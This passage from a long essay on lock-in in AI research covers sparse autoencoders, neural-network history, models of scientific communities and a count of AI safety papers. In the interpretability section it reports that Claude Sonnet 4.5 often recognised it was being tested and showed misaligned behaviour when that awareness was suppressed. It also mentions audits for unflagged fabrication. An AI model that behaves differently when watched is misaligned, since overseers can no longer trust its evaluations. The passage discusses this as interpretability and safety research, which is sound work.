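Peng and colleagues replied that the negative results all came from tasks in which somebody had already chosen the concept. A researcher who wants to detect mentions of dogs can collect examples and train a classifier. That approach doesn't work for finding out why some headlines attract more readers, because the researcher doesn't yet know which concepts to look for. An SAE can supply thousands of candidates to check against the data. Peng and colleagues also pointed to Anthropic's study of how Claude writes rhyming couplets. Using a method closely related to the SAE, Anthropic's researchers found that the model represented possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", before it began the second line.

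DeepMind's project offers some evidence that SAEs can help researchers find flaws in their data. Using an SAE, Smith and colleagues discovered that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well by looking for question marks. They doubted they would have noticed this with linear probes alone. They corrected the data before the final comparison, which helped the linear probe too. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in other datasets by running an ordinary classifier over a large collection of text and reading the passages it scored highest. They conceded that such a classifier finds one broad pattern, while an SAE can separate several.

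The distinction between known and unknown concepts explains the results well, but it narrows the original claim. Nanda's team had hoped for a readable account of any activation, which would have helped with tasks involving either kind of concept. Success at discovering unknown concepts is also harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of them.

Tests on artificial data, where researchers know the true features, give mixed results. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) reports that SAEs recovered only 9 percent of them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026) describes another experiment, in which one design recovered 98.4 percent with 20 active features but 23.4 percent with 50. Recovery can therefore depend heavily on settings that nobody knows how to choose correctly for a real model.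 A partial list of features could still suggest useful hypotheses, if researchers test them by other means.

SAEs have also recovered somewhat as a method for steering models. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features with tags from posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best matches from each site and tuned the steering strength for each feature. On several sites, the features steered Gemma about as well as light fine-tuning had in AxBench, though still not as well as a prompt. Because they kept only the best matches, the result applies to good features rather than typical ones. Prompts also scored higher with the new labels, so some of the concepts were probably easier.

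### SAEs and their successors in 2026

Research on SAEs continued after DeepMind's announcement. Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed 138 studies of SAEs in language processing in October 2026, although that total doesn't show whether the work had slowed. In December 2025 DeepMind released a larger collection of SAEs, covering every layer of its Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion weights. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, DeepMind confirmed that basic SAE research remained a low priority but hoped that others would find the collection useful. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a similar collection for the Qwen models and proposes using it in model development as well as interpretation.

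Many newer projects use transcoders, which predict a component's output from its input instead of reconstructing the activations they are given. Researchers can link transcoder features across layers to trace the steps behind an answer. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) cite a "surge of recent work" of this kind as the reason for the release.

Nanda's team moved towards problems where it could measure success directly. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests, partly because it could often tell that it was being tested. When researchers found a direction for this awareness and subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent. Finding this simple steering direction did not require a full list of the model's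 features.

Anthropic has also developed a possible successor to the SAE. Subhash Kantamneni, who had co-led the critical study at MIT, helped lead the work. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaces the list of features with ordinary text. One language model describes an activation, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction more accurate.

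The method helped Anthropic audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it represented the user as a Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated answers.

The descriptions can also contain false details. For a text about a royal dynasty, one might name a king the text never mentions. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased during training even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the method on auditing tasks, such as catching a model that had made something up without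 saying so. All the scores improved early in training, but some fell as training continued. As with SAEs, better reconstruction is therefore an unreliable sign of a more useful tool, but this time researchers tested for usefulness within months.

### Why the correction was quick

Only about 17 months passed between Anthropic's first SAE paper and DeepMind's announcement. The experiments needed little money or computing time. At the prices Wu and colleagues report, generating 144 training examples for each of 500 concepts would cost less than five dollars. Jørgensen and Hansen could run their whole experiment for most sites within a day on one graphics chip. By contrast, the neural networks that eventually became dominant in speech and translation would have taken years or even centuries to train on a 1990s workstation.

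The shared tools that attracted people to SAEs also made SAEs easier to criticise. Few outsiders could have trained a full set for a capable model, but AxBench appeared five months after DeepMind released one for free. The rival methods were old and simple, so critics could compare them with SAEs without first spending years developing an alternative.

DeepMind's willingness to publish its negative results also mattered. Its researchers had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and could have moved on without explaining why. Their announcement was more credible because they had helped build the method, and other groups could learn from it which experiments had failed. A company selling a product based on SAEs might have disclosed less.

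A quick correction can also be premature. Bourlard and his colleagues warned that a promising method often starts out behind a mature one. Requiring SAEs to beat linear probes could therefore end research that needs more time. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the eight SAE designs for signs of progress. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was too weak to distinguish from chance. This result justified moving some researchers to other work, but not stopping SAE research altogether.

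The delay slowed the DeepMind team's progress for perhaps a year. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team admits to "significant tactical errors" and says it learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs could deliver what it hoped. One critic called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". Linear probes were already familiar in 2023, so researchers could have made some of the comparisons earlier, at least on small models. They eventually changed course without new hardware or a new source of funding, so the field was not locked in as David defines the term.

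## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Interpretability researchers tested sparse autoencoders against simpler methods and began to change their research priorities within two years. Neural networks, by contrast, remained a marginal part of AI research from the late 1960s until 1986. The table gives short answers to the same five questions for all eight cases.

| Case | What dominated | What the field set aside | What held the leader in place | What dislodged it | What the delay cost |
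|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptrons, 1958–1986 | Symbolic AI | Neural networks | ARPA money, scarce computers, no way to train several layers | Back-propagation demonstrations in 1986 | 12 to 15 years on small problems |
| Expert systems, 1965–1993 | Hand-written rules | Probability, within AI | Early commercial success, special computers, trained staff | Maintenance costs and cheaper workstations | A late return to probability |
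| Speech and translation, 1975–2016 | Statistical models | Linguistic rules, later neural networks | Better scores, shared tests and data | Deep networks, in 2011 and 2016 | Probably a few years at most for neural networks |
| Support vector machines, 1992–2012 | SVMs | Neural networks | Similar accuracy on small datasets, ease of use, theory | The 2012 ImageNet contest | Perhaps a few years |
| Deep learning, 2006–2015 | Deep neural networks | SVMs and hand-designed features | Steady gains from data and computing power | Nothing so far | Unknown |
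| Transformers, 2017–2026 | Full attention in every layer | Recurrent networks and their relatives | Fit with existing chips, well-tuned software | Hybrids, in part | Probably little before about 2023 |
| Human feedback, 2017–2026 | RLHF | Debate, amplification, assistance games | Success in products, shared data | New versions of its parts | Unknown |
| Sparse autoencoders, 2023–2026 | SAEs | Linear probes and other simple methods | Free tools, hope of a readable account | Direct comparisons in 2025 | About a year for one team |

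The last column is the least certain, because it depends on how fast a neglected method would have improved if more people had worked on it.

### How leaders rose and fell

Most of the dominant methods started with a success that people outside the field could understand, and then attracted money and tools. XCON saved DEC money, AlexNet won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin, and ChatGPT turned a training method into a popular product. Each success encouraged people to build software, datasets or hardware for the same method, which produced the growing advantage in Arthur's model. For symbolic AI, ARPA's money probably mattered more than any single success.

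Neural networks later overtook the leading methods in public tests on tasks that outsiders cared about: transcribing telephone conversations in 2011, classifying photographs in 2012 and translating text in 2016. Graphics chips helped each time. The revival of 1986 fits this pattern less well. Its demonstrations, such as computing exclusive-or, had no practical use, but they mattered because they answered a well-known objection to neural networks.

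Small funders and neighbouring fields kept several of the losing methods alive. Widrow and Hoff's learning rule survived in telephone engineering and probability survived in statistics, while small grants from CIFAR helped sustain work on neural networks.

Expert systems are an exception because they declined when no other method was ready to replace them. Transformers and RLHF are also exceptions, since developers have modified them more than replaced them.

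### Did the better methods win?

The leading methods may have become dominant because they were better than their rivals. The best-known argument for this view is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that general methods that can use more computing power eventually outperform the alternatives by a large margin. In his account, researchers tend to plan as if computing power were fixed, so they build their own knowledge of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, but computing gets much cheaper over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, and further progress comes from search and learning, which can use the extra computing power.

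Sutton's first example is the program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through huge numbers of moves. Its win dismayed many computer chess researchers, who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go programs succeeded about 20 years later by combining search with learning from games they played against themselves. Sutton finds the same pattern in speech recognition and computer vision.

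This account fits the speech, ImageNet and transformer cases well. It is less helpful for choosing between two general methods. SVMs and convolutional networks both learned from examples, but the convolutional network won even though it had more human knowledge built in, since its design assumes that neighbouring pixels belong together. Linear probes outperformed sparse autoencoders despite taking far less computation to train.

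The best method can also win in the long run after years of lock-in. Sutton himself mentions researchers' psychological commitment to their approach, and writes that "Time spent on one is time not spent on the other", which comes close to a definition of crowding out. If merit alone decided the outcome, researchers should have switched soon after an alternative became workable. The approximate waits were:

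| Alternative | Workable from | Turning point | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-propagation on small problems | Early 1970s | 1986 | 12 to 15 years |
| Deep networks for speech and images | 2007 | 2011–2012 | 4 to 5 years |
| Neural translation | 2014 | 2016 | 2 years |
| Simple probes instead of SAEs | 2023 | 2025 | Less than 2 years |

The starting dates are matters of judgement. The one for deep networks, 2007, is when graphics chips became much easier to program. A wait of two to five years is hard to distinguish from the time people need to notice a result, check it and learn new tools. The wait for back-propagation was much longer, which makes it the strongest evidence for lock-in among these cases. However, the method may have been of little practical use until computers improved.

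Benchmark results can also make a winning method look better than it is. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) cites a review of metric learning, which trains programs to judge how similar two things are. Published scores had risen for years, but researchers had trained and tuned the new methods with more computing power than the old ones had received. After allowing for this difference, the review found very little progress in over a decade. Similarly, transformers overtook convolutional networks in image recognition, but convolutional networks became competitive again when researchers gave them some of the same engineering improvements.

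### The losers nobody remembers

Historians mostly write about losing methods that came back. A field might abandon 40 methods and see 4 of them later return to lead it. If the other 36 were all poor, the field was wrong to abandon only those 4. If half of the 36 would have succeeded with more work, it was wrong to abandon 22. Historians would mostly write about the same 4 methods in either case.

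Spiking neural networks could belong to either group. Like biological neurons, their units send a signal only when their inputs change, which uses much less energy. Researchers have proposed them as an alternative since the 1990s, but Fishman and Hancox-Li write that the networks never caught on, largely because they run poorly on standard hardware. Nobody knows how well they would work after decades of heavy investment. Fishman and Hancox-Li conclude that researchers can only find out whether an alternative is better by putting a similar amount of time and effort into it.

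The same gap in the record makes persistence look wiser than it is. Hinton and LeCun kept working on an unpopular method and were eventually proved right, so people ask them about it more often than they ask researchers who spent a career on a method that never worked. Eight prominent cases therefore cannot establish how often a field abandons good ideas, and nobody can test what more funding for neural networks in the 1970s would have achieved.

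### Zollman's model of divided effort

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman used a computer to rerun an imaginary history thousands of times, using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. In the model, medical researchers choose between an old treatment, which everyone understands, and a new one that may be better or worse. Each researcher tests only the treatment they currently think is better, so the new treatment yields evidence only as long as someone thinks it is better.

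In Zollman's example, the new treatment is better, but the two researchers who test it both get discouraging results. A discouraging result has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. By Bayes' theorem, each one multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds.

| Researcher | Initial belief that the new treatment is better | Treatment tested | Belief after hearing both results |
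|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | Old | 18% |
| B | 49% | Old | 30% |
| C | 51% | New | 32% |
| D | 66% | New | 46% |

All four now prefer the old treatment, so nobody will discover the mistake. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent. If D had seen only their own result, their belief would have fallen to 56 percent and they would have tried again.

Zollman then simulated groups that varied in size and in who heard from whom. Researchers in a ring, who heard only from their two neighbours, found the better treatment more often than researchers in a fully connected group, where everyone heard from everyone, but they took much longer. In a fully connected group, a run of unlucky results misleads everybody at once. Zollman also looked at groups of six in which only one person was still testing the better treatment. That person was almost three times as likely to give up in the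 next round in a fully connected group as in the most reliable arrangement.

Something similar happened in medicine after a 1954 study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the human stomach. Most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, but the study had relied on a stain that shows these bacteria poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea in the early 1980s and received a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

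### How far the model applies

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's model with many more settings. Zollman's simulations had used two nearly identical treatments, with success rates of 50 and 50.1 percent. In groups of ten, the ring's advantage shrank to less than 2 percentage points when the better treatment worked 51 percent of the time, and vanished at 52.5 percent. The advantage was also smaller in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, fully connected groups reached the right answer in 99.12 percent of runs, after 20 rounds on average. Rings reached it in every run but needed 1,977 rounds.

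Limiting communication therefore helps only when a small group, scarce data or very similar options make learning hard. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues prefer remedies that don't require anyone to ignore good evidence. Some researchers could keep testing both options, or the community could demand more data before dropping one.

They accept Zollman's more general point that a community benefits from a variety of views for a while. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* extends this idea to teams, which can preserve variety through individual stubbornness, imperfect communication or sparse contacts. In *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)*, Stafford describes an experiment in which groups did best when members saw each other's solutions only every third round. Members explored on their own between those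 rounds but could still copy a good solution.

Too much diversity also has a drawback. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) warns that mechanisms that promote diversity can stop a community from agreeing quickly on a successful theory. In a later version of Zollman's model, more groups failed to agree within 10,000 rounds when their members both held extreme initial beliefs and communicated little.

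What researchers tell each other may matter as much as how often they talk. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulated researchers who considered two theories of burning. In one, a burning solid releases a substance called phlogiston and should get lighter, while in the other it takes up oxygen and should get heavier. Half the researchers measured gas and half measured weight. When they shared only what each theory predicted, the gas group kept favouring phlogiston, but when they also shared how strongly they believed each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen. The simulation supplied both theories in advance, so it provides little evidence about how researchers come up with a new one.

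Zollman's model applies better to some periods of machine learning than to others. In 1998 the best SVM and LeNet-5 had the same error rate on handwritten digits, so one more misleading result could have changed people's minds. On ImageNet in 2012, the difference in error rates was too large for the pattern of communication to matter much. The model also gives each treatment a fixed success rate, whereas a machine learning method usually improves as more people work on it. A community could therefore measure the current performance of two methods perfectly and still choose the one with less potential.

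### What happens when a star scientist dies

The early deaths of eminent scientists allow a rare comparison in real science, because their timing usually has little to do with the state of the field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published far fewer papers in those fields, but papers by other people increased by 8.6 percent on average. The additional papers were unusually likely to be highly cited, and many came from people who were new to the field. According to a 2016 summary by NBER, the research organisation that published the working paper, newcomers often tackled the field's mainstream questions with ideas from elsewhere.

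The increase suggests that some outsiders with good ideas had stayed away while the star was alive. Azoulay and colleagues found intellectual, social and resource barriers to entry, so outsiders may have lacked the right background, contacts or funding, even if nobody deliberately obstructed them. The effect is moderate, and it comes from the life sciences, where laboratories often depend on one senior person. In machine learning, outsiders got a similar opening after 2012 from deep learning rather than from a star's death.

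### Costs and benefits of a single method

Using one method for many problems also has advantages. Fishman and Hancox-Li point out that a researcher who works on images can now borrow techniques from a paper about language, because both fields use transformers. If the models are open, many people can check them for security flaws and bias. But a flaw that everyone misses can affect all the systems that share the software, as happened with Log4j, a widely used logging program.

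Fishman and Hancox-Li are more sceptical of comparisons with physics, where unification often explains something. The kinetic theory of gases showed why several separate laws hold. The success of transformers on both text and images explains much less, because researchers don't know which features of the design are responsible, or whether a model that handles both uses the same internal mechanisms for each.

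A field that relies on one method also loses a way to check its results. Suppose two unrelated methods each get 10 percent of yes-or-no questions wrong, with independent errors. Both will be wrong on only 1 percent of questions, so their agreement is good evidence that an answer is right. Two transformers trained on similar text may make many of the same mistakes, in which case their agreement adds little evidence. The problem also affects biologists, economists and historians who use machine learning to test hypotheses.

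Fishman and Hancox-Li list several other risks. Engineers with a general-purpose model may stop consulting specialists in the subject. The companies that control such models gain influence over many areas of life. If many employers use the same model, an applicant whom it rejects for an arbitrary reason may be rejected by all of them. These arguments are mostly conceptual, and some apply to any widely used product, whatever its underlying method. Fishman and Hancox-Li also concede that an alternative has to work reasonably well to be useful as a check, so a field gains little from preserving a weak method unless somebody is trying to improve it.

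### Could AI make neglected methods cheaper to try?

AI systems now carry out parts of research, including writing code and running experiments. This could weaken lock-in by making unusual methods easier to try, as Kimi K3's help with its own low-level code suggests. A good coding assistant might have won over the engineers who found convolutional networks too hard to program in 2003, but it could not have made up for the slow computers that held back neural translation in 1997. Easier coding also doesn't give a neglected method more grants, jobs or attention from reviewers.

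The largest study of AI's effect on the range of research found signs of narrowing. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, and it found 310,957. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations.

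Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by converting each paper's title and abstract into 768 numbers, which placed papers on similar subjects close together. They repeatedly drew samples of papers and measured the distance from each sample's centre to its farthest paper. This distance was typically 4.63 percent smaller for papers that used AI. Papers that cited the same AI study cited each other 22 percent less than papers that cited the same non-AI study. Hao and colleagues think AI draws scientists towards established problems because they use it mainly where data are already plentiful.

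The study excludes computer science and mathematics, so it does not measure whether AI researchers are converging on fewer methods. Most of its data come from before language models could write useful code, and it misses papers that used AI without mentioning it in the title or abstract. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. They compare papers that used AI with papers that did not, so science as a whole may still cover as wide a range of topics as it would have without AI.

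*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) uses a simulation to study when such narrowing does harm. Each of 100 simulated researchers has a strategy of 20 yes-or-no decisions. The value of one decision depends on several others, so a change that helps one researcher can hurt another. In each round, a researcher copies a more successful neighbour, tries changing one decision on their own, or asks an AI for advice on ten decisions. Researchers keep a change only if it improves their results.

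Fazelpour and colleagues compared three ways of giving advice:

- *Uniform advice* recommends the settings of the most successful researcher to everyone. It reduced the diversity of strategies by 25 percent on average. Final results improved only if the ten decisions covered by the AI were largely independent of the other ten and researchers did not ask too often.
- *Randomised advice* recommends the settings of someone in the top tenth. It preserved the benefits at higher rates of use, but only when the two sets of decisions were largely independent.
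- *Personalised advice* recommends the single best change to a researcher's own strategy. It helped in many more situations, and at low rates of use it kept diversity about as high as it was without AI.

Uniform advice nearly always helped early on. But when researchers could explore 15 of the 20 decisions themselves, the early gain often turned into a loss because the group settled on one strategy too soon.

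Several assumptions make the AI look better than a real one. Researchers in the simulation immediately know whether a suggestion works, while real scientists may need years to find out. The personalised AI also has complete information about a researcher's strategy and exactly what each possible change would achieve. Another assumption makes the AI look worse, because asking it for advice takes a full round, as long as running an experiment. The simulation therefore leaves out the main reason to expect AI to reduce lock-in, which is that it could make experiments faster and cheaper. Hao and colleagues did not measure the time or money needed to try a new method either.

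The outcome probably depends on whether researchers use the time they save to test methods that used to take too long to program or to produce more papers with the leading method. The career advantages that Hao and colleagues found give them a reason to do the second, and any bias of AI agents towards well-known methods would make that more likely. Hallgren and colleagues recommend that AI systems for science keep considering several theories and report how strongly the evidence supports each one. A research agent designed this way could at least point out a neglected alternative, but someone would still have to fund the experiments.

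## What AI safety research concentrates on and what it may miss

AI safety is too young for anyone to know which methods it has wrongly neglected, but its papers show where researchers have concentrated so far. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, examined 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. They counted 34 safety papers in 2020, or 0.5 percent of that year's papers, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 percent. Over the six years, 72 percent of the safety papers were about interpretability, red-teaming or alignment training.

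### The count of conference papers

Silva and Oduro had language models classify the papers by title and abstract, in two stages:

1. The first model sorted every paper into safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. When it was unsure, it chose safety or ethics, so as to lose few relevant papers. This left 3,172 possible safety papers.
2. The second model read those abstracts again with longer instructions. It removed papers in which safety was only a side issue, and recorded the main topic, methods and evidence of the other 2,182.

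They defined safety research as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI to guard against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Aligning an AI system means getting it to pursue the goals people intend.

| Main topic | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 422 | 19.3% |
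| Alignment training, such as RLHF | 398 | 18.2% |
| Robustness to hostile inputs | 127 | 5.8% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 5.7% |
| Scalable oversight (judging work that people cannot check unaided) | 113 | 5.2% |
| Tests for harmful or untrustworthy output | 91 | 4.2% |
| Agent foundations | 37 | 1.7% |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 0.6% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11 | 0.5% |
| Control (containing a system that may be working against its users) | 2 | 0.1% |
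| Everything else | 82 | 3.8% |

The methods were even more uniform than the topics. Of the safety papers, 93.8 percent used automated metrics, which are scores that a program calculates. Only 1.1 percent included a study of people, and 0.8 percent included evidence from deployed systems.

Agent foundations, the mathematical and conceptual study of goal-directed agents in general, accounted for about 6 safety papers in 2020 and about 8 in 2025. Its share of safety papers fell from 17.6 to 0.6 percent because other topics grew faster, but the counts don't show that these topics crowded it out. Interpretability and related work also lost share, falling from 55.9 to 32.5 percent, even as it grew from 19 papers to more than 400. Most of the overall growth in safety papers came from work on attacking, defending and restricting language models, as companies released more chatbots.

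### What the count leaves out

Silva and Oduro checked the labels by running another developer's model on samples of the papers. In the first stage, the two models agreed 98 percent of the time on whether to keep a paper. In the second, they agreed 85 percent of the time on whether safety or ethics was central enough, although much of that agreement could be due to chance.

The definition of safety matters more than these errors. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used an earlier, broader definition that included robustness, uncertainty and all work on explaining a model's decisions. The newer collection contains 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller classified as safety, and Silva and Oduro's model classified only 27 percent of them that way. The newer definition is narrower, but it still includes general research on how models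 represent information, even in toy models, which probably enlarges interpretability's lead.

Silva and Oduro also left out workshops, journals, preprints, company reports, and the separate conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks. Safety researchers publish much of their work in such places and on internet forums. DeepMind's team, for example, announced in a progress update that it was pulling back from sparse autoencoders. The tiny numbers for control and deception are therefore weak evidence that the field ignores those topics. A count of papers also does not measure money or staff, since a student's project and the work of a fifty-person team each count once.

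### Betting on language models

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the safety researcher Steven Byrnes guesses that more than 95 percent of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance expect language models to develop smoothly into superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything. He thinks superintelligence will come from a different kind of program that works more like the human brain.

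Byrnes regards the brain as proof that such a program is possible. He describes the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as a single learning algorithm with roughly 100 million repeating units. The instructions for building it must be fairly simple, since they fit in the human genome, yet people have used the same design to invent farming, science and computers. Byrnes expects somebody to discover a similar algorithm eventually, and thinks it could be trained on something like one gaming graphics card. He estimates that turning it from an apparent curiosity into a superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years. These figures rest largely on his own interpretation of neuroscience, and he acknowledges that nobody knows how the cortex works.

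Byrnes expects brain-like AI to learn from an explicit reward, as the programs that learned Atari games did. Developers could adjust the reward by trial and error while the system was weak, but a mistake in a very capable system might be impossible to undo. *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2025) considers addressing this by giving the system particular desires, such as wanting to follow the law, or by basing its reward on human social instincts such as compassion. Byrnes thinks both plans have severe problems and has no better one.

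Byrnes argues that such an algorithm could still be undiscovered even though companies are spending billions on AI. Simple ideas can stay hidden for a long time, as wheels on suitcases did, although he concedes that such delays are rare when a breakthrough would be very profitable. He also predicts that language models will be no more important in finding the new algorithm than earlier research tools such as Google. If a language model instead discovers its own successor, the model's alignment will matter a great deal.

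The argument for studying other kinds of AI requires only that Byrnes have a reasonable chance of being right. Suppose that 95 of 100 safety researchers work on language models and 5 on brain-like AI, that each doubling of a group adds the same amount of progress, and that brain-like AI has a 10 percent chance of arriving first. Moving 5 people from language models to brain-like AI doubles the smaller group, for an expected gain of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The larger group shrinks from 95 to 90, which is a loss of 0.078 doublings. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.078 = 0.07, which is less than the gain, so the move is worthwhile. Under these assumptions, the best share of researchers for each kind of AI equals its chance of arriving first.

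Byrnes's critics can best respond by disputing the calculation's assumption that research on one kind of AI is useless for the other. Many tests and safety measures could be reused on a different system, and trustworthy language models could help people build and supervise it. Developers may also change language models gradually, as they have done with hybrid designs, which would give safety researchers time to adapt. Byrnes expects a sudden change instead, so the disagreement is partly about how much warning researchers would get.

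### Hard problems and easy ones

Brain-like AI is hard to study partly because researchers can't experiment on something that doesn't exist yet. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth, who works on alignment theory, argues that safety researchers drift away from hard problems in general. He compares them to a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. LeCun had used the same story against researchers who preferred methods with a good theory, so either side can use it against the other.

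Wentworth's main explanation is selection, which he illustrates with two imaginary newcomers. Alice works on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows even when something has tampered with the sensors people rely on. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and changes subject. Bob works on debate between AI systems and soon has some small results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. The field can fill up with people like Bob even if nobody believes his problem is more important than Alice's.

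Suppose 50 new researchers choose a hard problem and 50 choose an easy one, and anyone who gets no result in a given year leaves. If 20 percent of those on the hard problem and 80 percent of those on the easy one get a result each year, then after two years 2 researchers remain on the hard problem and 32 on the easy one. The share working on the easy problem has risen from half to 94 percent.

Wentworth thinks companies add a second kind of selection. If one adviser tells the head of an AI company that alignment is incompatible with racing to build powerful AI, and another says it might be compatible, the head has a strong motive to adopt the second adviser's views. Wentworth also thinks people flinch from a problem when they can't see where to start, and later find reasons for working on something easier.

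The selection argument is plausible, but it doesn't show that the popular problems are the wrong ones. Wentworth concedes that the easy problems might be the right ones, but mostly assumes they are not. His claim about flinching is almost impossible to test, because he treats researchers' defences of their choices as rationalisations. Tractability also doesn't fully explain the field's priorities. Wentworth's example of an easy problem is debate, yet scalable oversight, the area that includes debate, accounts for only about 5 percent of the papers in Silva and Oduro's count.

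One reviewer of the essay replied that much of what Wentworth criticises is sensible prioritisation, because a problem's importance matters little if nobody can make progress on it. The history of neural networks supports both views. Widrow was in Alice's position in the 1960s, and moving from multilayer networks to adaptive antennas was a good decision for him. But after enough people had made similar decisions, few were left to notice that replacing the sharp threshold with a smooth curve would solve the problem.

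### Benchmarks without an agreed answer

A test of whether Bob's work makes AI safer could settle the dispute over it, but *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) doubts that the field has one. The paper argues that benchmarks worked for most of AI's history because the right answers existed independently of the researchers. A photograph either contains a bird or it doesn't, and the rules of Go are fixed before the game starts. But whether a system is aligned, interpretable or safe depends on standards that people have to work out together and may keep disputing.

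Fairness, one of their examples, shows how reasonable standards can conflict. Imagine a program that predicts which people will commit another crime. In a group of 100 people, 50 will do so, and in a second group of 100, 20 will. The program flags 80 percent of the people who will reoffend and 20 percent of those who won't, and these rates are the same in both groups:

| | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
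|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Second group | 16 | 16 | 50% |

The program's error rates are equal, which makes it fair in one sense, but a flag is much less reliable for people in the second group, which is unfair in another sense. A benchmark could measure either kind of fairness accurately, but somebody must first decide which one matters.

Lotfi and colleagues accept that current safety benchmarks are real progress, but worry that researchers are competing to improve scores before anyone has checked that the scores track safety. Researchers have decades of experience with capability benchmarks, but not with safety benchmarks. Regulators are also starting to write benchmarks into their rules, where a poor choice would be much harder to correct.

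They explain a second cost using exaptation, a term from biology for when a trait that evolved for one purpose turns out to be useful for another. For example, bones from the jaws of early mammals became part of the middle ear. Ideas can be reused in the same way, but only if someone keeps working on them while they score badly. Machine translation researchers developed attention, which was later used in transformers and then in AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the structure of proteins. Nobody in the 1990s could have designed a benchmark that rewarded translation research for its future value to biology.

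Lotfi and colleagues agree that safety research needs metrics. They object only to making metrics the main way of choosing research before anyone has validated them. But the line they draw between the two kinds of question is less sharp than they suggest. Translation has no single correct answer, yet BLEU scores were good enough to guide decades of progress. Some safety questions do have definite answers, such as whether a model invented a fact or gave working instructions for a weapon.

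Sparse autoencoders provide evidence for both sides. The emphasis on reconstruction scores was the kind of mistake Lotfi and colleagues fear, but researchers needed other measurements to expose it.

### Harm to people and institutions

Silva and Oduro also conclude from their count that safety research pays too little attention to the people AI affects. Only 11 percent of safety abstracts mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of ethics abstracts. Eight safety abstracts mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

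The counting rules explain some of this difference. They did not treat a general reference to harmful content or catastrophic risk as harm to people, so an abstract about preventing engineered pandemics might not count. They also placed most research on social bias under ethics, whatever its authors called it. Silva and Oduro recognised this problem and checked the wording of all 254 papers that focused on race. Only three described the racial harm as a safety problem. Some of the others had found that safety measures themselves did harm, such as toxic-language filters that disadvantaged speakers of African American English.

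Silva and Oduro attribute the gap to the safety movement's intellectual history, which they connect to eugenics. Their count is not a test of that explanation, because a division of labour between two research communities would produce similar numbers.

Roytburg and Miller measured how separate the AI safety and AI ethics communities are. They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 safety and ethics papers from 2020 to 2025, then traced who had written papers together. They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were between authors in the same category. Of the pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9 percent were connected within five steps, compared with 21.5 percent when the researchers shuffled the labels at random. The separation is incomplete, since 51 percent of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields.

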